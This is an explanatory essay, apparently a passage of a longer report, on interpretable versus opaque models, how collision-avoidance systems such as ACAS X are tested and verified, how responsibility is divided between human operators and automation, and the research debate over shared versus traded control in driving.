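- When the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.
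- A separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead.
- People who understand a model can find errors in it and in the data, which can make the next version more accurate.

Many models may also fit the same data almost equally well, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is simple. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, though the search may not find one.

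The argument is strongest for tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. It is weaker for images, sound and free text, because a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. A model has to combine many of them into useful features, which people may not recognise.

Recent results for tabular data mostly show interpretable methods performing only slightly worse than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three methods of each kind on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. The best interpretable method was within about 0.02 of the best opaque one on six datasets and 0.064 behind on the seventh. Much of this success came from XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be interpretable. Without it, the better of the two older interpretable methods, logistic regression and decision trees, was as much as 0.19 behind. These scores were reported by XNNTab's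 own developers. XNNTab's advantage also helps transparency only if people can understand the features it has learned.

Interpretable methods can also require more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen of them on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. The best methods for predicting a number were usually explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate effect for each variable, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula.

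Whether there is a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability remains disputed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. Another study, of policy decisions, found no direct trade-off and that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. A designer with tabular data should therefore try an interpretable model and measure any loss of accuracy before accepting an opaque one. Collision avoidance also has meaningful inputs, but it requires a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, so results from single predictions may not apply to it.

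### Testing instead of explaining

Engineers can have good evidence that a system is safe without understanding each of its decisions. For collision avoidance, they start with a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. The US model used nine months of radar tracks. From this model, engineers generate millions of encounters and count the near collisions.

Near collisions are rare, so engineers make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. This is called importance sampling:

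estimated risk = (1/N) Σ I(x) p(x)/q(x)

Here N is the number of simulated encounters, and I(x) is 1 if encounter x ends in a near collision and 0 otherwise. The realistic probability of the encounter is p(x), and its probability in the altered simulation is q(x). If the simulation makes an encounter 1,000 times too common, each near collision of that kind counts a thousandth as much.

Engineers can also search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find the most likely ways ACAS X could fail. This can uncover weaknesses that don't show up in average results, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

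A certifier can compare the test results with the same numerical standard whether the system uses rules or tables. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the International Civil Aviation Organization requires a risk ratio of 0.18 against aircraft without collision avoidance equipment and 0.04 against aircraft with it.

Such simulations estimate the average risk for traffic that resembles the model, but are much less informative about traffic the model leaves out. EUROCONTROL based its encounters on European traffic recorded mostly in 2015 and 2016, so it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service. Flight tests help correct the simulations, but they include far too few encounters to measure the risk of a rare collision. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters during two major tests.

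### Proofs and simple backups

A mathematical proof can cover every case within stated limits, including cases that simulations miss. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) applied formal verification to a model of ACAS X advisories. The model describes each advisory by the vertical speeds it allows, the acceleration the pilot should use and the delay before the pilot responds. A safety proof based on such a model applies only while the real aircraft and pilot satisfy the model's assumptions.

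Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks. Some have compressed the large ACAS X tables into neural networks, which are even harder to read. Katz and colleagues describe how a verification tool can check that such a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. They report that this early work helped start a field that now covers other safety-critical systems. But proving one property does not show that the network behaves well in other situations, or that the engineers chose the right property.

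When engineers cannot verify a complex system well enough, they can add a simple backup and verify the backup instead. A monitor checks whether the system is approaching a safety limit and, if it is, hands control to the backup. Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture, or runtime assurance.

For example, suppose an opaque program drives a delivery vehicle and the backup only brakes. If the vehicle travels at v metres per second, the backup takes t seconds to act and the brakes slow the vehicle by a metres per second every second, it needs

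stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

The stopping distance at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The monitor must switch to the backup before a stationary obstacle is 15 metres away. Engineers can verify this without understanding how the program chooses its route.

The guarantee fails if the sensors miss the obstacle or if braking is weaker than assumed on a slippery road. It also does not show that the driving program is good, since a poor one might trigger the backup constantly. This approach needs a limit that a monitor can measure and a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is often safe for a slow vehicle, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a monitor may have no simple way to recognise a wrong medical diagnosis.

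Backups can also interfere with each other. EUROCONTROL warns that fake satellite-navigation signals can trigger a ground-proximity warning even when an aircraft is high above the terrain. This warning has priority, so the collision avoidance system cancels any resolution advisory and issues no new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends.

### Who needs an explanation, and when?

Pilots need to know immediately what to do during an advisory, which lasts 25 seconds on average in European airspace and leaves little time for an explanation. EUROCONTROL advises them not to assess whether the advisory is necessary, because only later data analysis can establish that reliably.

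An earlier version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend less steeply, and some did the opposite. One study found 15 such responses to initial advisories in French airspace during 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Levelling off is sometimes a larger change than the situation requires, but the designers accepted this because the instruction is easier to understand. They did not add an explanation of the reason for the manoeuvre.

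Pilots can learn the reasons in training. EASA wanted crews to know that ACAS Xa may issue different alerts than TCAS does, and at different times. EUROCONTROL recommended teaching them that some very close encounters produce no advisory, and that an advisory may come without a timely traffic warning first. A crew that expected ACAS Xa to behave exactly like TCAS might mistake a missing advisory for a fault.

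Certifiers have more time and need evidence about the whole range of operation rather than an explanation of a single advisory. The published standards contain the logic of both systems, so independent groups can run their own tests. Certifiers also need to know the assumptions behind a test or proof, because a good risk ratio from an unrealistic traffic model is weak evidence of safety.

Accident investigators need to reconstruct individual decisions. Both systems broadcast each resolution advisory with information about the other aircraft, which helps analysts find problems that arise in service. TCAS version 7.0, for instance, could fail to reverse an advisory when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as happened in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. Version 7.1 added logic to detect this situation.

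An investigator could use the recorded sensor data and the right version of the table to recompute the cost of each option behind an ACAS X advisory. This would show which option had the lowest cost and by how much. To find out why, the investigator could change the probability model or the costs and recalculate the table. That requires more detailed records than the broadcast provides, including records of how the engineers chose the costs.

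Moving explanations to training and later review works for collision avoidance because pilots are supposed to follow the advisory, not judge its quality. But an air traffic controller deciding whether to accept a suggested heading needs evidence about that particular conflict before sending the instruction.

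## Whether responsibility can be divided clearly

When an automated system suggests a heading and an air traffic controller decides whether to send it, the controller is responsible for that decision. This division of roles looks clear, but it is fair only if the controller can influence what happens. Automation often reduces a person's influence without changing their responsibility, so a clearly stated division may put the blame on someone who could have done little to change the outcome.

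### How a duty can outlast influence

Sometimes an organisation gives people a duty without the authority they need to carry it out. Douer and Meyer call this a double bind. The organisation can end it by changing the controls or the duty.

In other cases, the person has the authority but no independent information. Suppose the same software collects every reading in a control room and recommends what to do. The operator may reject a recommendation but has nothing to check it against. A second sensor that bypasses the software would help the operator judge the recommendations, which another override button would not do.

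A person's influence can also be small because the automation is very accurate. Even someone with full authority and good information will usually agree with automation that is almost always right, so the outcome is nearly always what the automation would have produced alone. If this person disagreed more often, the results would probably be worse.

Companies are creating similar duties for software written with AI. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. This makes clear who approved a change, but the senior engineer has real influence only if they have enough time and knowledge to find faults.

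Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create such gaps because nobody can predict their behaviour. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) reviews the debate since then. Some philosophers distinguish several gaps, which arise when nobody deserves blame, nobody can explain the decision to the public, or nobody has a duty to prevent the next accident. Others, such as Peter Königs, doubt that the gaps are a serious problem and expect existing institutions to cope with them.

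### The moral crumple zone

Somebody may be blamed for a system's failure even if nobody deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

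One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

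The operators made the accident worse, but other people had shaped what they could see and do. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft. As the nose rose further, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The manufacturer knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them,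 but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports mostly emphasised the pilots' confusion.

How regulators certify autopilots can add to the problem. Under the US guidance that Elish cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate does not cover whether a surprised pilot can use that time well. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot appears to have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. That rule has not changed for decades, while automation has taken over more of the flying.

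Operators do not always get the blame. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the software and the machine's manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and that investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them. Operators are more likely to become moral crumple zones just after a well-publicised accident in which they visibly acted or failed to act.

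In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver's inattention and Uber's decision to rely on the driver as the backup both mattered.

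Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and they mostly concern American press coverage, so they do not show how often operators receive too much blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes studies with contrary findings. In one, people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. In another, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. Study participants may judge more calmly than the public does after a real death, but these results make it unlikely that people always blame the nearest human.

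### Measuring the human's share

To tell whether an operator has received too much blame, an investigator needs some measure of the operator's influence. Douer and Meyer's responsibility model defines the human's share as the uncertainty left in the outcome once the automation's information is known, divided by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the system finally carries out. Y is everything the automation contributed, including the data it collected, its analysis and the action it chose. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

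H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible action.

Suppose an aid advises turning left or right equally often, and the controller follows it 90 per cent of the time in both cases. Before anyone sees the advice, left and right are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

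The controller's share is therefore 0.47 / 1, or about 0.47. It drops quickly as the controller follows more of the advice.

| How often the controller follows the advice | Controller's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 |

Sensible operators follow better advice more often, so improving the automation reduces their share of responsibility even if they do their job perfectly. Douer and Meyer prove a version of this for a model in which software classifies objects and a person makes the final decision. The person's share falls as the software gets better at telling two kinds of object apart, an ability measured by d′. In their main numerical example, the person's share is below 20 per cent once the software's d′ is more than twice the person's, even though the person can override every decision.

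Operators also have a larger share of responsibility when they disagree with the designers about which errors matter most. In one example, the software's d′ is three times the operator's. The operator's share is below 10 per cent when operator and designers weigh errors similarly, but between 40 and 50 per cent when they weigh them very differently. If the designers accepted many false alarms to avoid missing anything, an operator who cares more about false alarms has good reason to overrule the software.

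### What the share leaves out

Douer and Meyer's calculation requires the probabilities of the automation's outputs and the person's actions, and assumes that these stay stable. If people are still learning to use the system, the share of responsibility changes, so a single figure can be misleading. When they apply the calculation to classification software, Douer and Meyer also assume that the person behaves rationally, knows how good the software is and has information independent of the software's.

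The model does not include time, so it assigns the same share of responsibility to a person who must approve each action as to one who can only veto it, even though doing nothing blocks the action in the first case and lets it go ahead in the second.

The share also does not measure how good or how important the person's contribution is. A controller who ignores the aid and tosses a coin has a share of 1, because knowing the advice does not help predict the controller's decision. A controller who rejects only the 1 per cent of advice that is wrong has a share of about 0.08, but may have prevented every collision.

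A low share does not prove that the person relied on the advice either. Suppose a controller and an aid each independently pick the right one of two equally likely answers 95 per cent of the time. They agree in 90.5 per cent of cases, so the controller's share is about 0.45 even if the controller never sees the advice. In the model, the person's share includes only what cannot be predicted from the automation's information, so it excludes whatever both work out for themselves.

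Finally, the share is an average over many cases, so it may not describe a single accident. A controller who follows 99 per cent of the advice might one day reject a correct heading and cause a collision. The average of 0.08 would badly understate this controller's influence on that day. Designers need the average to compare systems, but investigators need to know what the person could have changed on the day. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) therefore adds two measures for single past events.

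### What people contributed and what they felt

People may not rely on automation as they should according to the model. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* with 60 students who acted as quality inspectors. Each student saw a series of rectangles and decided whether to accept or reject each one. Defective rectangles were longer on average than good ones, but their lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified each rectangle.

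The researchers controlled the students' accuracy by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Students with the harder task could be right about 69 per cent of the time unaided, and those with the easier task about 87 per cent. Every student did 100 trials with a weaker aid, also about 69 per cent accurate, and 100 with a stronger aid, about 87 per cent accurate. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one.

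| Participant and aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker participant, weaker aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker participant, stronger aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger participant, weaker aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger participant, stronger aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted most of the pattern, but weaker participants with the stronger aid had almost four times the predicted share of responsibility. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the aid too often. As a result, their d′ with the aid was 2.0, while the aid alone had a d′ of 2.3, so they would have done better by following it every time.

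This is a direct conflict between safety and one version of clear roles. An employer could increase operators' influence by encouraging them to disagree with the automation, but this would add errors if the operators are much worse at the task than the automation. Giving them better information would be safer, because they would then have good reasons to disagree.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two equally sensitive aids. One weighted errors in the same way as the students' points. The other was set so strongly to avoid missing defects that it also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. The students' share was 43 per cent with the first aid, against a predicted 12 per cent, and 85 per cent with the second, against a predicted 73 per cent. The students were right to rely less on the second aid, but they again had more influence than was optimal under the model.

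Students rated their own contribution higher when their measured share was larger, but their opinion of the aid explained more of the variation in these ratings than their actual contribution did. This suggests that operators with an unfounded belief in the automation may feel less responsible than they are.

The ratings came from questions about how much participants had used the aid, so they reflect felt influence more than guilt or duty. Participants also rated whether a human using the aid remained responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, agreement on the seven-point scale averaged 5.9 for the weaker aid. For the stronger aid, it averaged 5.0 among stronger participants and 4.3 among weaker ones. Even when participants thought they had contributed little, they did not completely reject human responsibility. But the students faced no inquiry or lawsuit, so operators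 in real accidents may see their responsibility differently.

### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Douer and Meyer calculate one person's influence. Tibebu and Shemtaga's Accountability Incompleteness Theorem states that responsibility for an outcome cannot always be divided among everyone involved.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI system. In the hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a physician reviews the recommended treatment, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic program, so each member of the loop influences the others.

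Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome can have a share of the responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that party knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party has a share above some minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
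- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They then measure each AI member's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it takes actions outside those its supervisor would approve. The other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest product among the AI members and n the number of members in the smallest such loop. The proof has four steps:

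1. Some outcomes depend only on the loop's members. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share of the responsibility for them.
2. The AI's private beliefs and independent actions limit how well any member can foresee the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga put this limit at 1 − A. By foreseeability, no member's share can exceed it.
3. The n shares can therefore add up to at most n(1 − A).
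4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if n(1 − A) is less than 1.

Rearranging the last inequality gives the threshold: the axioms conflict when

A > 1 − 1/n

The threshold for A is 0.5 in a loop of two and about 0.67 in a loop of three. In the hospital example, the two programs in the loop have products of 0.255 and 0.175, so A is 0.175, which is below the threshold, and there is no conflict. In an invented financial trading system with a loop of three, A is 0.621 and the shares could add up to 1.137, just enough to cover all the responsibility. If A rose to 0.7, they could add up to only 0.9, leaving 10 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. If the AI's outputs go to people but nothing comes back to it within the same decision, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is.

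Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that more transparency cannot remove the conflict while autonomy stays fixed. This is clearly true of audits and logs that people read afterwards, because these do not change what anyone could foresee at the time. A live display can bring the supervisor's beliefs closer to the AI's, but in the model this counts as a reduction in the AI's autonomy.

Suppose the least autonomous AI in a loop of three scores 0.9 for independent action and 0.8 for independent belief. The product of these scores is 0.72, which is above the threshold. If a better display reduced the belief score to 0.7, the product would fall to 0.63 and the conflict would disappear, even though the AI would act without its supervisor's approval as often as before. Transparency in the ordinary sense can therefore resolve the conflict within the model.

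### Which axiom could go?

Foreseeability is the best axiom to drop, because a share of responsibility and a probability measure different things. Suppose a driver speeds past a school, taking a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a child, and hits one, with nobody else contributing. Foreseeability caps the driver's share at 1 per cent, but completeness requires it to be 100 per cent, so the axioms conflict even in an ordinary accident with no automation. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible for taking a foreseeable risk.

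The same example casts doubt on Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Their argument requires the members' probabilities of the outcome to add up to at least 1, but for a rare accident they usually add up to much less.

A weaker axiom could require only that responsible parties could have foreseen a serious risk. Their shares would then have no numerical cap, so the proof would not work. Responsibility gaps might remain, but only for harms whose risk nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

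Step 2 is also weak because someone who knows little about an AI's private beliefs may still predict an outcome that nearly always happens. For example, traders may not know which shares their programs will buy, but can be almost certain that they will buy something today. Independent beliefs and actions don't by themselves keep the probability of an outcome below 1 − A.

Attributability causes trouble because step 1 of the proof considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, which excludes designers and employers from the start. Few real accidents are like this. Uber, for example, was outside the loop because it was not reacting moment by moment to the car and its driver, but its decision about the automatic braking affected the crash. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if the axiom requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome.

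Relaxing completeness only raises the threshold. If a division has to assign only a fraction g of the responsibility, the threshold becomes 1 − g/n. For a loop of three and g = 0.8, it rises from 0.67 to 0.73. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard any unassigned part as a failure of governance, but a society might accept that part of an accident was bad luck and still compensate the victims. Dropping non-vacuity would change nothing, because the proof doesn't use it.

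With A at 0.7, the theorem also implies that a loop of three can take on at most 0.9 of the responsibility and a loop of four at most 1.2, so adding a fourth member who foresees no more than the others would remove the conflict. This is odd because, in practice, responsibility is usually harder to assign when more people contribute. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands.

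The model also assumes that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed and that each loop settles into a single stable result, and real systems may not fit these assumptions either. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups and confirmed that the calculations behave as the theorem says, but they have not measured the autonomy of any system in use. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that responsibility for current AI systems cannot be divided. It is more useful as a warning that feedback between people and independent AI systems can make outcomes hard for every participant to foresee.

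### Meaningful human control

If operators of accurate automation rarely change the outcome, a requirement to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee much control. In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and officials began to ask for "meaningful human control" instead. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase an influential definition in 2018, with two conditions:

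- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

An air traffic aid would meet the tracking condition if it kept aircraft apart by the margins that controllers consider safe and adjusted its advice when a storm closed part of the sector. It would not meet that condition if it saved fuel by cutting those margins. It would meet the tracing condition if, for example, a named manager had approved the aid for that traffic after learning how it fails.

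The tracking and tracing definition gives different answers from the model of Douer and Meyer, who assume that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for the outcome. In their model, a controller who almost always accepts good advice has a small share of responsibility, even though the whole system may still track the controller's reasons. The share is largest for a controller who tosses a coin, although the result then tracks nobody's reasons. Tracking and tracing seem closer to what people want from control, while the numerical share is useful for identifying operators whose supposed control makes no difference.

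But tracking and tracing are harder to measure. The people involved may have conflicting reasons, as when managers want more flights and controllers want wider margins, and the definition doesn't settle whose reasons should prevail. An organisation could also formally meet the tracing condition by naming a manager who signed a form without understanding the system.

Longo asks, more practically, that people be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does during its design, use and later review. Longo also warns that organisations may turn such principles into logs and confirmation prompts that show control on paper without helping anyone exercise it. A test of meaningful control should therefore check whether people can detect and stop bad actions, as well as whether the records name someone responsible.

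### Joint liability, designers and employers

Courts can divide fault between several parties instead of holding only one responsible. Some legal systems also use joint and several liability, under which each party that contributed to an indivisible harm may have to pay for all of it. If an operator, an employer and a software company together caused such a loss of £900,000, the victim could recover the full amount from the employer without working out who contributed what. The employer could then try to recover part of it from the software company.

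This solves compensation better than blame. The party with the most money may pay more than its fair share, and the payment doesn't show which decision should change or whether anyone deserves punishment.

To prevent the next accident, it makes sense to give more responsibility to designers and employers, who often have more influence than the operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats accidents as results of whole systems, including the organisations that build and run them. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so looking for the part or person that failed may miss the cause.

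One example is MCAS, the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had argued to regulators that a similar system already worked well in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. Boeing could have corrected that argument before the aircraft entered service, something the pilots had no way to do during a flight.

Even if designers can't foresee every action of a complex system, they can foresee kinds of failure. For example, researchers have known for decades that people monitor reliable automation poorly, so a company that relies on constant human attention should expect lapses. Responsibility is harder to assign when hundreds of people may have contributed to a design, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Kroll and colleagues recommend making requirements and responsibilities traceable, so that an investigator can find out who accepted a known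 risk and why.

Operators should still keep some duties. They may notice things that nobody planned for, and Douer and Meyer warn that people who contribute very little may lose motivation. Their duties need to match their authority, information and time. For an air traffic aid, an organisation could divide the duties like this:

| Party | Duty | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Reject advice that shows specified warning signs | Authority to reject it, a separate view of the traffic and enough time |
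| Employer | Train and staff the control room, and keep the aid within its operating limits | Records of workload, errors and near misses |
| Software company | Test the aid, disclose known failures and correct them | Reports of failures in service |
| Regulator | Decide whether the combined system is safe enough to use | Tests with controllers as well as with the software alone |

If the aid sends two aircraft towards each other, an investigator can check whether each party had what it needed. A controller who had time and a clear view but never looked has failed in their duty. If the employer had doubled the traffic and left the controller only two seconds for each decision, the employer would bear most of the responsibility, even though the controller pressed the button.

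## Sharing control or handing it over

A driver's duties are easiest to state when only one party steers at a time. But a driver who has been watching the automation steer may take over late or badly (the out-of-the-loop problem). If the driver and the automation steer together, the driver stays involved and can correct a mistake sooner, but it is harder to tell who steered the car.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, compare these two designs. In traded control, either the driver or the automation does the task at a given moment. In shared control, both do it at the same time, and either could do it alone under the right conditions. One car can use both designs. For example, a driver might leave the speed to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, while sharing the steering with the automation.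 Automatic emergency braking is also traded control, although the car takes over without the driver's agreement.

### From an intended path to a force on the wheel

The kind of shared control that researchers have studied most in cars is haptic, meaning that it works through touch. The steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, and a motor adds a turning force (torque) that the driver can feel. A simple version repeats four steps many times a second:

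1. The automation chooses a path.
2. It calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on that path.
3. The motor pushes the steering wheel towards that angle.
4. The driver gives way, helps or resists, and the wheel turns according to the combined force.

For the second step, the automation can aim at a point on the path a short distance ahead, a method called pure pursuit. The front wheels then need an angle of

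δ = arctan(2L sin α / d)

where L is the distance between the axles, d is the distance to the point, and α is the angle between the car's heading and the point. For the third step, a simple rule makes the torque proportional to the remaining error:

T = K(θ_wanted − θ_actual)

where θ is the angle of the steering wheel and K is the stiffness of the guidance.

Suppose the axles are 2.7 metres apart and the point is 15 metres ahead, 5 degrees to the left. The front wheels need to turn about 1.8 degrees. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the automation's target for it is 27 degrees. If the driver holds it at 20 degrees and the stiffness is 0.1 newton metres per degree, the driver feels a pull of 0.7 newton metres to the left. The driver can resist this pull without switching the automation off.

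The designer divides authority by choosing K. If K is low, the driver hardly notices the guidance and is almost driving manually, but if K is high, the driver can hardly overrule it. The force also provides some transparency, because the driver can feel which way the automation is steering, although not why.

### Six pitfalls and a debate

The three authors developed their arguments in classroom debates over about ten years. Abbink argued for haptic shared control, De Winter for traded control, and Petermeijer looked for common ground. They started from six pitfalls of traded control, which Abbink expected shared control to reduce. The objections in the table are De Winter's, except the one about wandering attention, which is Petermeijer's.

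| Pitfall of traded control | Abbink's case for shared control | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the traffic or the automation's mode | The driver feels what the automation intends | The force can be too weak to notice, so the driver may not know whether the system is on |
| Losing manual skill | The driver keeps practising | Physical guidance often fails to help people learn movements, and may hinder them |
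| Too little work, then suddenly too much | The driver always has some work | Warnings to keep hands on the wheel add work |
| Taking more risks because the car helps | The problem remains, but designers can counter it | In one simulator study, average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h |
| Relying on the automation too much | The driver cannot let go of the wheel | Attention can wander while the hands stay on the wheel |
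| Not using helpful automation | The driver can correct it without switching it off | Drivers dislike a wheel that pushes against them and may turn the system off |

The evidence for some of these pitfalls is thin. De Winter found few experiments on whether automation erodes skill. In one comparison, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups also flew different aircraft. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people did worse at a tracking task after a break of one or two years. They recovered in about 15 minutes, but a driver may have only ten seconds to take over.

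Abbink's most striking evidence is a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone using traded control left the road. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes another experiment, by Mulder and Abbink, in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2 per cent of cases with shared control and 21.2 per cent with manual control. That result favours shared control over manual control, but does not show how shared control compares with traded control.

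De Winter replied that a total failure just before a curve is rare, and that shared control improves ordinary driving only slightly. On a narrow simulated road, drivers were on average 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. Automation alone can already do this task well.

The strongest evidence for traded control comes from emergencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested automated steering that could avoid a pedestrian, and also tested what happened when it steered into oncoming traffic instead. De Winter used their results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them:

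- **Traded control:** 10 collisions.
- **Shared control with strong guidance:** 55 collisions.
- **Shared control with weak guidance:** 228 collisions.

Shared control did worse because drivers sometimes failed to follow good guidance. De Winter calculated that traded control would still result in fewer collisions than shared control even if the automation were right only 75 per cent of the time. But the calculation covers only real emergencies and leaves out false alarms during ordinary driving, when a sudden swerve could cause a crash. Abbink also considers emergency systems a separate matter, because they act when a person no longer could.

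Petermeijer argued that the choice between shared and traded control depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the automation can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, which favours traded control. In more complex traffic, it may fail without warning, which favours shared control, where the driver's hands stay on the wheel. In the busiest city streets, even shared control may have to switch off. Petermeijer presented this as a hypothesis, since few experiments have compared the two designs using the same automation. In one test-track study that did, the car passed close to a parked car, and drivers preferred shared control even though they had to push against the wheel.

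Abbink and De Winter agree on more than their debate suggests. Abbink accepts traded control once manufacturers can take responsibility while the automation is driving. The two still disagree about how soon automation will be reliable enough for that in ordinary traffic, and about how much weight to give rare failures compared with the human errors that automation prevents.

### Does feeling in control mean being in control?

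In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the designs from the driver's point of view. They examined whether drivers felt they had meaningful human control, in the sense of tracking and tracing, and whether the drivers' behaviour matched that feeling.

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a simulated two-way road, where they had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. The car kept to 50 km/h, so participants controlled only the steering. After practice, each person did one manual run, four runs with shared control and four with traded control. In every automated run, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist at some point. The researchers had told participants that the automation might fail and that they would need to intervene.

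In the traded version, a steering force of more than 0.2 newton metres gave the driver full control. The automation gradually took over again once the driver's force had stayed below that level for a second. After each automated run, participants rated seven feelings from 1 to 10, including control, responsibility and being understood by the car. The researchers also recorded reaction times, steering forces and how close the car came to a collision.

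Drivers with shared control reacted to the failures 1.33 standard deviations faster. Their peak force was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and their time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The difference in reaction time may be partly an artefact, because the researchers identified the driver's first response differently in the two designs. They calculated time to collision the same way for both, so it is better evidence that shared control made the failures less dangerous.

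Unexpectedly, drivers felt more in control on runs where they had reacted more slowly (p = 0.01), after allowing for the design and the other measures. This may be because a late reaction needs a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when their steering force conflicted less with the automation's. But the automation followed a fixed path and could not adapt to anyone, so a smooth ride can make drivers feel understood when they are not.

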